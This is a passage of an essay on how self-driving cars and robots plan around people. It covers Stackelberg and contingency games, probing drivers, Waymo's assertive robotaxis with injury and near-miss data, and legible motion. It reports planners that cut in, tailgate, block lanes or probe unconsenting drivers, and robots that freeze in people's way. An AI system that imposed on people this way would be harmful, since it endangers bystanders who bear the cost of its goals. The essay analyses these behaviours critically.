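R_H is the driver's reward, which the researchers learned from examples of human driving, and R_R is the car's. The inner problem is to predict how the driver would respond to one possible path. The outer problem is to find the path that gives the car the highest reward, given the driver's predicted response. Game theorists call this a *leader-follower* game, or Stackelberg game, because one side commits to a move and the other adapts to it. Like the joint planner in the cafeteria, the car replans after every step.

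The planner found tactics that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to slow her down, and blocked two lanes to make her use a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly so that she would go first, which shows that a planner can influence people without forcing them.

### A driver who can always be pushed

Suppose a driverless car's lane is about to end, and a woman is driving slightly behind it in the next lane. Cutting in ahead of her saves the car 4 seconds. She can brake and lose 2 seconds, or hold her speed and hit the car, which is as bad for each of them as losing 1,000 seconds. Braking is better for her, so the planner cuts in, predicting that she will brake. It would do the same if she had to brake so violently that it was as bad for her as losing 20 seconds, or 200, because braking would still be better for her than crashing and the car's reward does not include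 her loss.

This reverses the roles in exploited yielding, since the machine now relies on the person to give way every time. In Chicken, each side prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, and a leader can pick that one. *Game Theory in Formula 1* (2025) states more generally that, for any equilibrium of a simultaneous game, a leader can find a solution at least as good for itself.

The forecast also leaves out drivers who don't react. If 1% of drivers haven't noticed the car, the crash risk from cutting in is equivalent to an average delay of 10 seconds. Cutting in saves only 4 seconds, so the car should wait. But the planner assumes that the other driver notices the car and even knows its planned path in advance.

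*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses the same approach to improve traffic flow and acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver. In the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), Sadigh called the resulting behaviour "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". Whether it is assertive or bullying depends partly on who had the better claim to the gap, which neither equation includes.

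### Hierarchical games

The obvious fix is to let the driver influence the car too. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) does this with two planners that work over different time spans.

The strategic planner looks 5 seconds ahead, in steps of half a second. At each step the car moves, the driver responds, and the car can adapt to her response at the next step. The car still leads, but the planner no longer assumes that she plans around the car's whole future path. It models her responses as noisily rational, which allows for some bad choices. The tactical planner looks only half a second ahead but models the car's movement in more detail. It chooses a short path based partly on the strategic planner's rating of the position where that path ends.

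The strategic game is practical to compute because it leaves out most of the physics. One version tracks only the distance between the cars, their relative speed and the driverless car's position across the road. This gives about 74,000 possible situations, and the researchers solved the game for each one in advance and stored the results in a table.

Fisac and colleagues tested the planners on a simulated two-lane highway with a simulated driver. In the harder of two merges, the car started behind the driver in the other lane. With the tactical planner alone, the car overtook the driver but never merged, while with the combined planners it did both. The researchers then added the part of Sadigh's method that calculates how each change in the car's path would alter the driver's response. They report that the car then tried to merge before it had finished overtaking and collided with the driver.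 They attribute this kind of aggression to the assumption that a driver will make way in advance.

The combined planners were sometimes aggressive too. In one overtaking test, the car first came up close behind the driver to press her to change lanes, a strategy the researchers call "tailgating". It went round her only if she stayed in her lane. In another version, the car reached 40 metres per second (144 km/h), about 5 metres per second above its target speed.

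Fisac and colleagues point out that a car's aggression depends on the objective its designers give it, and they had rewarded theirs for being ahead of the driver. A more realistic model of the driver can prevent crashes caused by expecting too much of her, but it can also make the car better at pressuring her if its objective rewards that.

### Counting the other driver's loss

Another repair is to change the planner's objective, as in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), where the planner penalises a path for leaving the other driver worse off than she could have been. Adding this term also made the model fit recorded human driving significantly better, presumably because people try to be courteous too. But the researchers found it hard to decide how much weight to give courtesy, and they warned that copying human drivers may not produce the behaviour we want from a car.

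Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, set this weight with a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*. It is an angle, φ (phi), that determines how much someone cares about another person's reward relative to their own:

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

In the merging example, letting the car in costs the driver 2 seconds and saves the car 4.

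| Orientation | Angle | Change in her utility if she lets the car in | Does she let it in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −4.2 | No |
| Egoistic | 0° | −2.0 | No |
| Prosocial | 45° | +1.4 | Yes |
| Altruistic | 90° | +4.0 | Yes |

The other driver makes room if her angle is above about 27 degrees. A self-driving car estimates that angle by predicting her path for each of several angles and checking which path best matches how she is driving.

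Schwarting and colleagues tested these predictions on recordings of 92 merges on a US highway. Their baseline assumed that each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers reduced the mean squared error in predicted position by 5%. Giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. Most of the gain therefore came from estimating how much drivers cared about each other, rather than from the game alone. The 25% reduction in squared error corresponds to a reduction of about 13% in the typical distance error.

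Estimates of the angle could change within seconds, even though its name suggests a stable personality trait. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic, then prosocial as she dropped back to leave a gap, then egoistic again once the other car was in. The angle may therefore be more useful for summarizing a driver's current behavior than for judging her personality.

Designers can also choose an angle for the car itself, which sets how much weight it gives to another driver's delay relative to its own. If cutting in saves the car 4 seconds but delays the driver by 20, any angle above about 11 degrees makes the car wait. But at 45 degrees it would still cut in to save 4 seconds while delaying her by 2, even if she had right of way. Weighing her delay limits how much the car can impose on her, but the car also needs rules about whose turn it is.

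### Games without a leader

Schwarting and colleagues also dropped the leader-follower game. They argue that it suits a four-way stop, where the first to arrive goes first, but that in much of traffic nobody can say who should lead. In their simultaneous game, the driver responds to the car's plan, the car adjusts to her response, and so on until the two plans are in equilibrium. To save time, the researchers solved the mathematical conditions for both plans to be optimal together.

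This stops the car from automatically taking the first move, but as in Chicken, there may be two equilibria. The calculation can reach a different one depending on whether it starts by guessing that the driver will brake or hold her speed. Two cars that start from different guesses could both decide to go.

*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a similar conflict, in which both cars start from rest and both have the role of leader. Another test uses a car that keeps a steady speed and never responds, which is a good check on any planner that counts on a reaction.

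Recent measurements suggest that no single type of game fits all traffic. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) used recordings of real vehicles to work out which driver adjusted first, how the other responded and whether that order stayed the same. It found simultaneous moves, turn-taking and stable leader-follower patterns, so a planner that always assumes the same structure will sometimes misjudge who is adapting to whom. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, still lists choosing realistic rewards as a difficult problem and calls for tests of whether simulated drivers settle on the same equilibria as people.

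These games also require more computation as more people join. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a map of who affects whom to pick a few road users to treat as players. In simulated junctions, this required less computation than including everyone. It may also cause less needless waiting than the usual method of playing a separate game against each road user.

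### Probing to find out who will yield

All these planners need to know something about the driver, but her behaviour may reveal little until the car does something that affects her. A driver who has seen the car and one who is looking at a phone can behave the same way while both keep to their lanes.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, made the car seek this information. They added a reward for reducing its uncertainty:

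reward = [H(b_now) − H(b_next)] + λ × R_goal

Here *b* is the car's belief about the driver, H is the entropy of that belief (a measure of uncertainty), and R_goal covers progress and safety. The weight λ sets how much R_goal matters compared with learning.

Suppose a self-driving car estimates a 50% chance that a nearby driver is attentive, which is one bit of uncertainty. If attentive and distracted drivers would both carry on as before when the car stays in its lane, staying there won't change the estimate. But suppose that 90% of attentive drivers would slow down if the car edged towards their lane, and only 20% of distracted ones would. After edging over, the car would raise its estimate to 82% if the driver slowed down and lower it to 11% if she didn't. On average, this removes about 0.4 bits of uncertainty.

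In simulations, this reward led the car to nudge into the next lane, brake in front of the driver and inch into a junction. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) later reported that such probing improved the car's efficiency as well as its estimates.

Probing people's intent can easily turn into pushing them. In a simulation in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car first tests how fast the driver behind it wants to go. Because she is stuck behind it, the car would otherwise assume that she wants to go only as fast as it does. If she prefers a high speed, such as over 23 metres per second, the car uses that information to choose her lane for her, slowing down to block her until she changes lanes.

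### Keeping a plan for each possibility

A car can also plan for evidence that will probably arrive anyway. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian in the middle of the road who may keep walking or turn back. The paper's planner makes a plan for each possibility, but the plans must share the same moves until the *branching time*, the estimated time at which the person's intent will become clear.

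In symbols, the car chooses one path z_θ for each possible intent θ (theta) so as to minimise

sum over θ of b(θ) × J(z_θ, the person's path under θ)

where b(θ) is the probability of that intent and J is the cost to the car. The person's path under each intent is in turn their best response to the car's path for that intent, so neither side leads.

In the earlier merge example, there is a 60% chance that the driver will make room and a 40% chance that she will hold her speed. The figures below are the car's losses in seconds, and this time a clash counts as 100.

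| What the car does | She makes room | She holds her speed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves over now | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Drops back behind her now | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Eases off for a second, then chooses | 1 | 6 | 3 |

A planner that acts on the other driver's most likely intent changes lanes now, while one that expects to stay uncertain about it drops back. A contingency planner slows slightly, then merges ahead of her if she makes room and behind her if she doesn't.

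The benefit depends on how clear the evidence is when it arrives. If the car misreads the driver 10% of the time and acts on its reading, its average loss rises to about 7 seconds, which is worse than dropping back at once. Peters and colleagues reduce this risk by replanning every 0.2 seconds, so a car that is still unsure can keep both plans open for longer if it has enough road left. They estimate the branching time by imagining the person following each predicted path and counting the steps until the car would be nearly certain which path the person was on.

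Simulations covered the pedestrian example and a car overtaking a driver who might change lanes, each with 70 starting positions and five settings for how closely people were expected to follow the predicted paths. The contingency planner and a planner that expected to stay uncertain both failed in less than 1% of runs, but the contingency planner's paths scored better on the planning objective. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often. A contingency planner given the true branching time did better than the one that had to estimate it, so there is room to improve the estimate.

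The planner needs a list of possible intents, so it can misjudge someone whose intent isn't on the list. It also slows down quickly as drivers are added. By the scaling Peters and colleagues describe, one more driver with two possible intents doubles the number of combinations and makes the calculation take roughly eight times as long. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) uses contingency games as the lower level of a two-level planner.

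### Tests with real drivers

Simulated drivers tend to suit the planners they are used to test. Peters and colleagues generated theirs from the same kind of game their planner solved. The driver in Fisac's simulations could accurately predict the car's movement over the next half second. Schwarting and colleagues used recordings of real people, but those people could not respond to the planner.

The two 2016 studies did include people who could respond. In the first, ten licensed drivers used a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. When Sadigh and colleagues rewarded the car for influencing the drivers in a particular way, they generally changed their behavior in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted. Drivers slowed when the car merged in front of them, moved left or right when it blocked the other lanes, and went first at the junction more often when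 it backed up.

The probing study had eight participants aged 21 to 26, who either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The software's average estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 66% for attentive drivers and 34% for distracted ones, across both cars that probed and cars that only watched. Probing made the estimates significantly more accurate for both groups.

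Together, these studies are good evidence that a car can influence drivers and learn from their reactions, but weak evidence that it can do so safely. Nobody in a simulator can get hurt, and the studies had too few participants to reveal rare but dangerous responses. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), which lets a person drive against a planner in simulation, explains that experiments with physical vehicles are often "costly, risky, and difficult to scale".

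*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people in linked simulators had to merge with no assigned right of way, under 11 combinations of speed and spacing. A useful next test would replace one person in each pair with a planner to see whether people give way to it as they do to each other, and whether they still do so after several encounters.

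### Probing people who never agreed to it

A passenger in a driverless taxi has chosen to ride in it, but the driver it nudges towards has not agreed to be tested. The probe is also riskiest for distracted drivers, the people it is meant to detect.

Human drivers often edge towards a gap to see whether anyone will let them in, and other drivers mostly accept it. But a company that programs a whole fleet to probe in this way is making one decision that affects far more people. If 10,000 cars each probe 50 times a day and one probe in 10 million causes a crash, the fleet will cause a crash about every 20 days.

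The car can also back off. When the driver in the simulator study was distracted, the car returned to its own lane, braked less in front of her, and stopped or reversed at the junction. That is reassuring only if the probe leaves enough room to retreat. Braking in front of a distracted driver uses up some of the distance she would need to stop.

The best defense of probing is that not probing is risky too. When the car only watched, it sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones. If its lane is ending and it has to merge, a small nudge now may be safer than a full merge based on a wrong guess. This argument is much weaker when the car can wait.

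Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people would accept being probed, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed. A reasonable limit would be to allow only probes that stay safe even if the other person never notices them. A car could move towards the line within its own lane or creep up to the edge of a junction, but it should not brake in front of someone just to see how they react.

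## Assertive robotaxis and robots in public

In 2025, Waymo was making its robotaxis more assertive on public streets. This is the closest anyone has come to testing what happens when thousands of assertive cars encounter people who never volunteered for a study. Simulator studies can't show that, although they can show that an assertive car influences the people around it.

### Why Waymo made its cars bolder

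Robotaxis first annoyed people in cities by stopping too much. In Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), the robotaxi company Cruise explained that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for long periods because they err on the side of caution when unsure of the safest path. Waymo's cars also had a reputation for caution. In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Bindley writes that a Waymo used to let the other car go first when both reached a stop sign at the same time. One passenger spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it.

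Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that it could not have expanded in San Francisco otherwise. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Traffic rules forbid crossing a double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic. A human driver would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do so too.

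Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk in front of a Waymo when it started accelerating, as soon as he was past the front of the car. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn. Passengers had fewer complaints. The one who had earlier been stuck behind the furniture now thought Waymos drove as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed other cars closely enough to startle her.

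It is hard to tell how much of this Waymo intended. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, and the company described its aim and one example of the new behaviour but not the settings it had changed.

Some of the complaints are also older than the change. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a test in which Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk near his home. NBC News reporters interviewed 30 San Francisco crossing guards in 2024 for *Crossing guards say driverless cars nearly hit them in crosswalks*, and about a quarter described close calls. One guard with 11 years in the job said that driverless cars had nearly hit her three times in a year. The cars were therefore failing to give way to some pedestrians while other drivers still thought of them as timid.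 A single scale from cautious to bold does not describe this well, because a car can wait too long for other cars and still not wait long enough for pedestrians.

### The injury record

Any harm from bolder driving should eventually show up in injury figures. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with the 58 expected at the average human rate. The table gives some figures for crashes with any reported injury.

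| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police records for non-freeway roads in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

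The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a comparison with sober, attentive ones would favor Waymo less. Waymo also accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, considers the question open and argues that cities have better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The reduction in injuries, though, is large enough that it would remain even if the benchmark were quite inaccurate. Outside support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

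Waymo's figures combine every version of its software, so they cannot directly isolate the effect of the bolder style, but comparing two editions of them gives a partial answer. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports estimates of 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, based on a little over 170 million miles driven by the end of 2025. The cars drove roughly another 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, after Ludwick had described the change, and the cumulative reductions are now 82% and 93%. If the injury rate had doubled in those six months, the reduction in crashes with injuries would have fallen to about 75%.

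This is decent evidence that assertive driving did not cause a large rise in injuries, but the before-and-after comparison isn't clean, because people were already noticing the new style in September 2025 and Waymo was also changing other parts of the software. Understanding AI also reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and judged that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

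The table shows the smallest improvement in front-to-rear crashes. Hard stops may be part of the reason, as the researchers who filmed shuttles in Oslo feared. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports that hard braking has also injured test drivers.

### People who had to step back

Injury rates exclude pedestrians who jump out of the way in time. If a Waymo made somebody do this once every 10,000 miles, it would happen about 27,000 times over the distance in Waymo's analysis without changing the injury rate.

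Even some injuries would be missing, because Waymo compares only crashes in which something touched its car. Police records leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so this keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes a cyclist who swerves to avoid a Waymo and falls without touching it.

No other official record fills the gap. The San Francisco news site The Frisc notes that NHTSA's crash database includes the death of KitKat, a neighbourhood cat that a Waymo killed in 2025. The database does not have to include near misses with people. Arizona legislators proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed to advance, according to SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026).

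Journalists have therefore had to assemble the evidence from scattered records. For an investigation broadcast in June, CNN (2026) examined about 1,200 incidents, using calls for service, police reports and records of city council meetings. Its reporters found hundreds in which a Waymo seemed to have trouble with an everyday situation. Some cars drove on the wrong side of the road, and one drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix with a passenger inside. SFist's summary adds complaints from San Francisco about close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs.

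Waymo answered that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its more than half a million weekly trips. That is probably true of the incidents CNN found, but nobody knows what share of all incidents those were, because few people who step back from a car call the city about it. Complaints can show that these incidents happen, and roughly how, but not how often.

The incidents CNN describes also include opposite failures. A car that doesn't yield to a pedestrian is too bold, while one that blocks a fire engine has usually stopped where it shouldn't. One lawsuit involves both kinds of harm. A cyclist says she suffered brain and spinal injuries when she collided with Waymos that were blocking a bike lane.

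The most alarming cases may not appear in injury records. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) lists a robotaxi that narrowly missed a toddler in a crosswalk. flyingpenguin's *The Waymo Problem*, a post on a blog hostile to the company, describes a father jumping in front of a Waymo to save a child. If a parent has to do that, a count of zero injuries reflects the parent's reflexes as much as the car's driving.

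### Measuring who gave way

Traffic engineers have long studied near misses because crashes are too rare to learn from quickly. One of their standard measures is *post-encroachment time*, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Suppose a woman crosses 1 metre in front of a stopped taxi. If the taxi accelerates at 2 metres per second squared as soon as she is clear, it reaches her path 1 second later. If it first waits 2 seconds for her to get to the kerb, the gap is 3 seconds. Schreiber was in effect complaining about a short post-encroachment time.

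The measure is easy to record with a camera, but it can miss bullying. Suppose the woman is about to walk in front of a moving taxi, sees that it isn't slowing and jumps back. If she crosses 4 seconds after the taxi goes through, the post-encroachment time looks comfortable, even though she had to give way to avoid being hit. If she had run across in front of the taxi instead, hurrying would also have lengthened the gap.

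A count of *forced stops* would catch the first case. An observer records each time a person who had priority stopped, turned back or sharply changed pace as a vehicle approached, then divides the total by the number of encounters. Some people stop out of politeness or because their phone rings, so the share is informative mainly as a comparison between robotaxis and human drivers at the same crossing, or between robotaxis before and after a software update.

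Forced stops are also common enough to be useful for comparing software versions. Waymo's cars have injured a pedestrian about once every 39 million miles, so a new version could double that risk for months before anyone could tell. If people had to stop in 1% of encounters with the old version and 2% with the new one, about 2,300 encounters with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A busy fleet could collect those in days. Its sensors already track the people around each car, though footage from an independent group's cameras at a few crossings would be more convincing.

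Complaints are easier to count, but the number depends on who chooses to complain, and a video that spreads online can double it in a week. They are most useful for deciding where to put the cameras. NHTSA has begun asking for them. It opened an investigation after a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. The agency is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" for a place with young pedestrians at drop-off time, which depends on how it was driving before the child appeared. It also told Waymo to report separate totals for complaints, legal claims and citations, among other things.

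### Delivery robots on the pavement

Delivery robots are much slower and lighter than cars, so they rarely put anyone at risk of serious injury. They inconvenience people mostly by being in the way.

In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair, described crossing a road and finding a delivery robot standing still on the dropped kerb she needed to get off the road. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. The robot had stopped when unsure, which designers usually regard as safe. In September 2025, a video from West Hollywood, California, showed a Serve Robotics robot stopping in front of a man on a mobility scooter, who then ran into it.

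A stationary robot is a nuisance to a person who can step off the kerb, but it may block the pavement for someone using a wheelchair. A robot 60 centimetres wide on a pavement 1.5 metres wide leaves 90 centimetres, just enough for most wheelchairs, while two robots side by side leave only 30 centimetres.

Several robots together can block a sidewalk. In late summer 2026, a group of Coco delivery robots filled one in Chicago. A runner captioned her video of them "run route was crowded this morning", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). Coco said an error had made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The company apologised. Rerouting is sensible for a single robot, but it caused trouble here because all of them did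 it at once.

Cities have done more to manage the robots than to restrict them. Chicago admitted them under a pilot programme, and in late 2025 residents petitioned the city to suspend the programme until the city published data on safety and accessibility. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are exploring data-sharing and ways to raise revenue from the robots, which could make pavements more accessible. Wider pavements would help everyone, but a fee doesn't help a wheelchair user who is stuck in the road today. A more direct rule would forbid robots from stopping on dropped kerbs and require companies to report each violation.

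California now lets police issue citations to companies that operate robotaxis, and SFist reports that Los Angeles officials are backing penalties for robotaxis that block traffic or emergency crews. Together, these measures would give companies a reason to avoid both freezing and rule-breaking.

### How people rate assertive machines

People's opinions of a bold machine depend a lot on their relationship to it. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Chandrayee Basu, Anca Dragan and colleagues let people ride in a simulated driverless car with different driving styles. People tended to prefer the style they thought was their own, but it was more defensive than the way they actually drove.

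Suresh Kumaar Jayaraman and colleagues studied pedestrians rather than passengers in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2019). They put 30 people on foot in a virtual street with cars that drove defensively, normally or aggressively. Aggressive driving reduced trust, but less so where traffic lights controlled the crossing. That fits the doorway experiments, where people had never agreed to the rule about who goes first.

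How a robot asserts itself also matters. Franziska Babel, Johannes Kraus and Martin Baumann tested 15 ways for a robot to get its way in a conflict with a person, in two online experiments with 61 and 93 participants. They reported in 2021 that friendly and neutral approaches were more acceptable and more effective than negative ones. Threats and commands made some people afraid or more inclined to resist. Participants only imagined the encounters, so the study is better evidence of what people find acceptable than of what they would do on a pavement.

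None of these studies followed people for months as they got used to a machine or learned that it would always back down.

### Where assertiveness becomes bullying

An investigator can apply the earlier definition of bullying to a real encounter by asking what would have happened if the person had kept going at the same pace. If the machine would have slowed or stopped in time without trouble, it was not relying on the person to get out of the way. If they would have collided, the machine was relying on the person to move, and whether that was bullying depends on who had the better claim.

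| Case | Who had the better claim | If the other person had carried on | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crosses a double yellow line to pass a parked truck, with no one coming | Nobody else wanted the space | No conflict | Assertive |
| The same, with an oncoming car close by | The oncoming driver | The driver would have had to brake hard or crash | Bullying |
| Car accelerates just behind a man who has cleared its front | The pedestrian, until he had passed | No collision | Inconsiderate, but nobody had to give way |
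| Car drives past a man who has stepped onto a marked crosswalk | The pedestrian | Depends on whether the car would have braked | Bullying if it would not |
| Robot stops on the dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs | The wheelchair user | She could not have carried on | Bullying in effect, though the robot never moved |

The last case stretches the definition, because the robot did not push ahead. It still left a person in danger by occupying a space she had a better claim to, so stopping is a safe default only when nobody needs the place where the machine stops.

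By this test, much of what Waymo says it set out to do is defensible. A passive car always burdens someone, whether the driver behind it, the passenger thrown forward when it brakes, or the cyclist who has to leave a blocked bike lane. When the car yields too readily to one person, it often delays many others who had no say in it. There is no sign in the injury record that the bolder fleet has hurt more people.

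Greater assertiveness did not stop the cars from freezing, however. On 4 July 2026, months after the change, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Waymos blocked intersections in the crowds afterwards, and some drivers were stuck behind them for more than three hours (*Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, The Star, 2026, a New York Times report). Several cars ran out of battery and had to be towed. In November, California banned Waymo from its freeways after incidents that included the attempt to pass a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The same fleet was still too hesitant in one place and too bold in another. In both cases the cars did not understand the situation, and making them more assertive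 overall could not fix that.

In the crosswalk case in the table, Waymo could replay the encounter in simulation and find that its car would have stopped if the pedestrian had kept walking. The pedestrian couldn't know that. From the kerb, a car that is ready to brake at the last moment looks the same as one that won't brake at all, so a sensible person steps back in either case.

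## Showing intention through movement

If a car brakes a few seconds earlier, a pedestrian at the crosswalk can see that it is going to stop before she has decided whether to step back. Here the person has to predict what the machine will do, rather than the other way round, and the machine can choose movements that make this easier.

### Predictable and legible movement

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, which combines two 2013 papers, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) distinguish two properties of movement that people often treat as one. Movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly and confidently infer it from the movement. They compare the difference to handwriting, which people expect to be neater in a note to someone else than in a diary.

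When only one goal is plausible, predictable movement is usually legible too. But if two cups stand close together and a robot reaches directly for one, as people would expect, most of the movement looks like a reach for the other.

The model assumes that the observer expects low-cost paths, where cost might mean length or effort. She judges each goal by how efficient the path so far would be as a way of getting there:

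P(goal | path so far) = exp(−C − V_now) ÷ exp(−V_start) × P(goal) ÷ Z

Here C is the cost of the path so far, V_now is the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from the robot's present position, and V_start is the lowest cost from where it set off. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The legibility score is then a weighted average of her belief in the true goal over the whole movement, which lasts T seconds:

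legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

The weight T − t is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, when the goal is obvious anyway.

### A robot and two doors

A robot starts 6 metres from a wall, opposite the midpoint between two doors that are 4 metres apart. It is going to the right-hand door, and a woman is waiting to see which one it leaves free. If each metre of path carries a penalty of 2 units, she considers a path 1 metre longer than necessary about seven times less likely than the shortest one.

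The direct path is 6.3 metres long. The robot could instead head diagonally right until it is in line with the door, then go straight ahead, for a total of 6.8 metres.

| Distance travelled | Her belief in the right-hand door, direct path | Her belief, bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 61% | 73% |
| 2 metres | 75% | 90% |
| 3 metres | 88% | 97% |
| 4 metres | 96% | 98% |

At half a metre per second, the bend adds 1 second to the robot's trip. The woman becomes 90% sure after 4 seconds instead of 6.4, so she can set off 2.4 seconds sooner. The legibility score rises from 0.74 to 0.84.

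In simple cases with two goals, the formula always scores a wider swing higher, however absurd the path becomes. A real observer would eventually decide that the robot was broken or going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the robot can make its path by exaggerating.

### Testing legible movement

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online for their first experiment. Some of them watched a dot, a two-armed robot or a person reach for one of two objects, and stopped the video when they thought they knew which. Quick, correct answers earned higher scores. Legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have earned 2.5. The type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

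Other participants rated how well each movement matched their expectations. They rated the direct path higher for the dot and the person, but not for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach, each described a different movement. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object. A designer who wants predictable movement therefore can't assume that everyone expects the direct path.

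A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied how far the dot could exaggerate its movement. Legibility rose until the cap on cost reached 40, then levelled off. Then 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident of the right answer when the cap was 40 than when it was 320. At 320, they were more inclined to think the dot was going to neither object.

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea with a real robot and 18 people. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one it was and collect the matching tea ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the cup in 33% less time with legible reaching than with predictable reaching. When the cups were far apart, the type of reaching made no difference.

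The whole task did not become significantly faster, partly because some people looked back to check that they had guessed right. Participants also tended to rate the legible reach as more predictable, but when 16 other people only watched videos, about 70% said the direct reach was closer to what they expected. People who need to read a movement may come to see whichever movement helps them as the natural one.

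In a corridor, people need to know how a robot will pass them more than they need to know where it is going. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth in a hallway 2 metres wide as a slow robot came the other way. They measured how long before the closest approach the person and the robot were already on course to pass with at least 0.8 metres between their centres.

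| What the robot's movement emphasised | Time in hand |
|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 seconds |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 seconds |
| A passing side, chosen at random | 1.22 seconds |
| A passing side, adapted to the person (two versions) | 1.16 and 1.63 seconds |

The random version did well even though it often moved to the opposite side from the one people usually chose, so following local habit can't explain the whole gain. But a robot that moves aside early makes room even if nobody interprets its movement as a signal. Participants did not find it significantly easier to tell where any of the robots was heading, which suggests that making room accounts for part of the gain.

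Another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The two adaptive versions again settled the encounter earlier, with 1.8 and 2.4 seconds to spare, compared with 0.8 for the robot that added no emphasis. These participants did not rate the robots differently, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the benefit seen in their movements.

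### What a braking car looks like from the kerb

Pedestrians already judge a car's intention from how it moves. *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (Lee, 2024) reports that 30 people in virtual-reality headsets could tell from a slowing vehicle's movement whether it was yielding to them, and crossed more often when it was.

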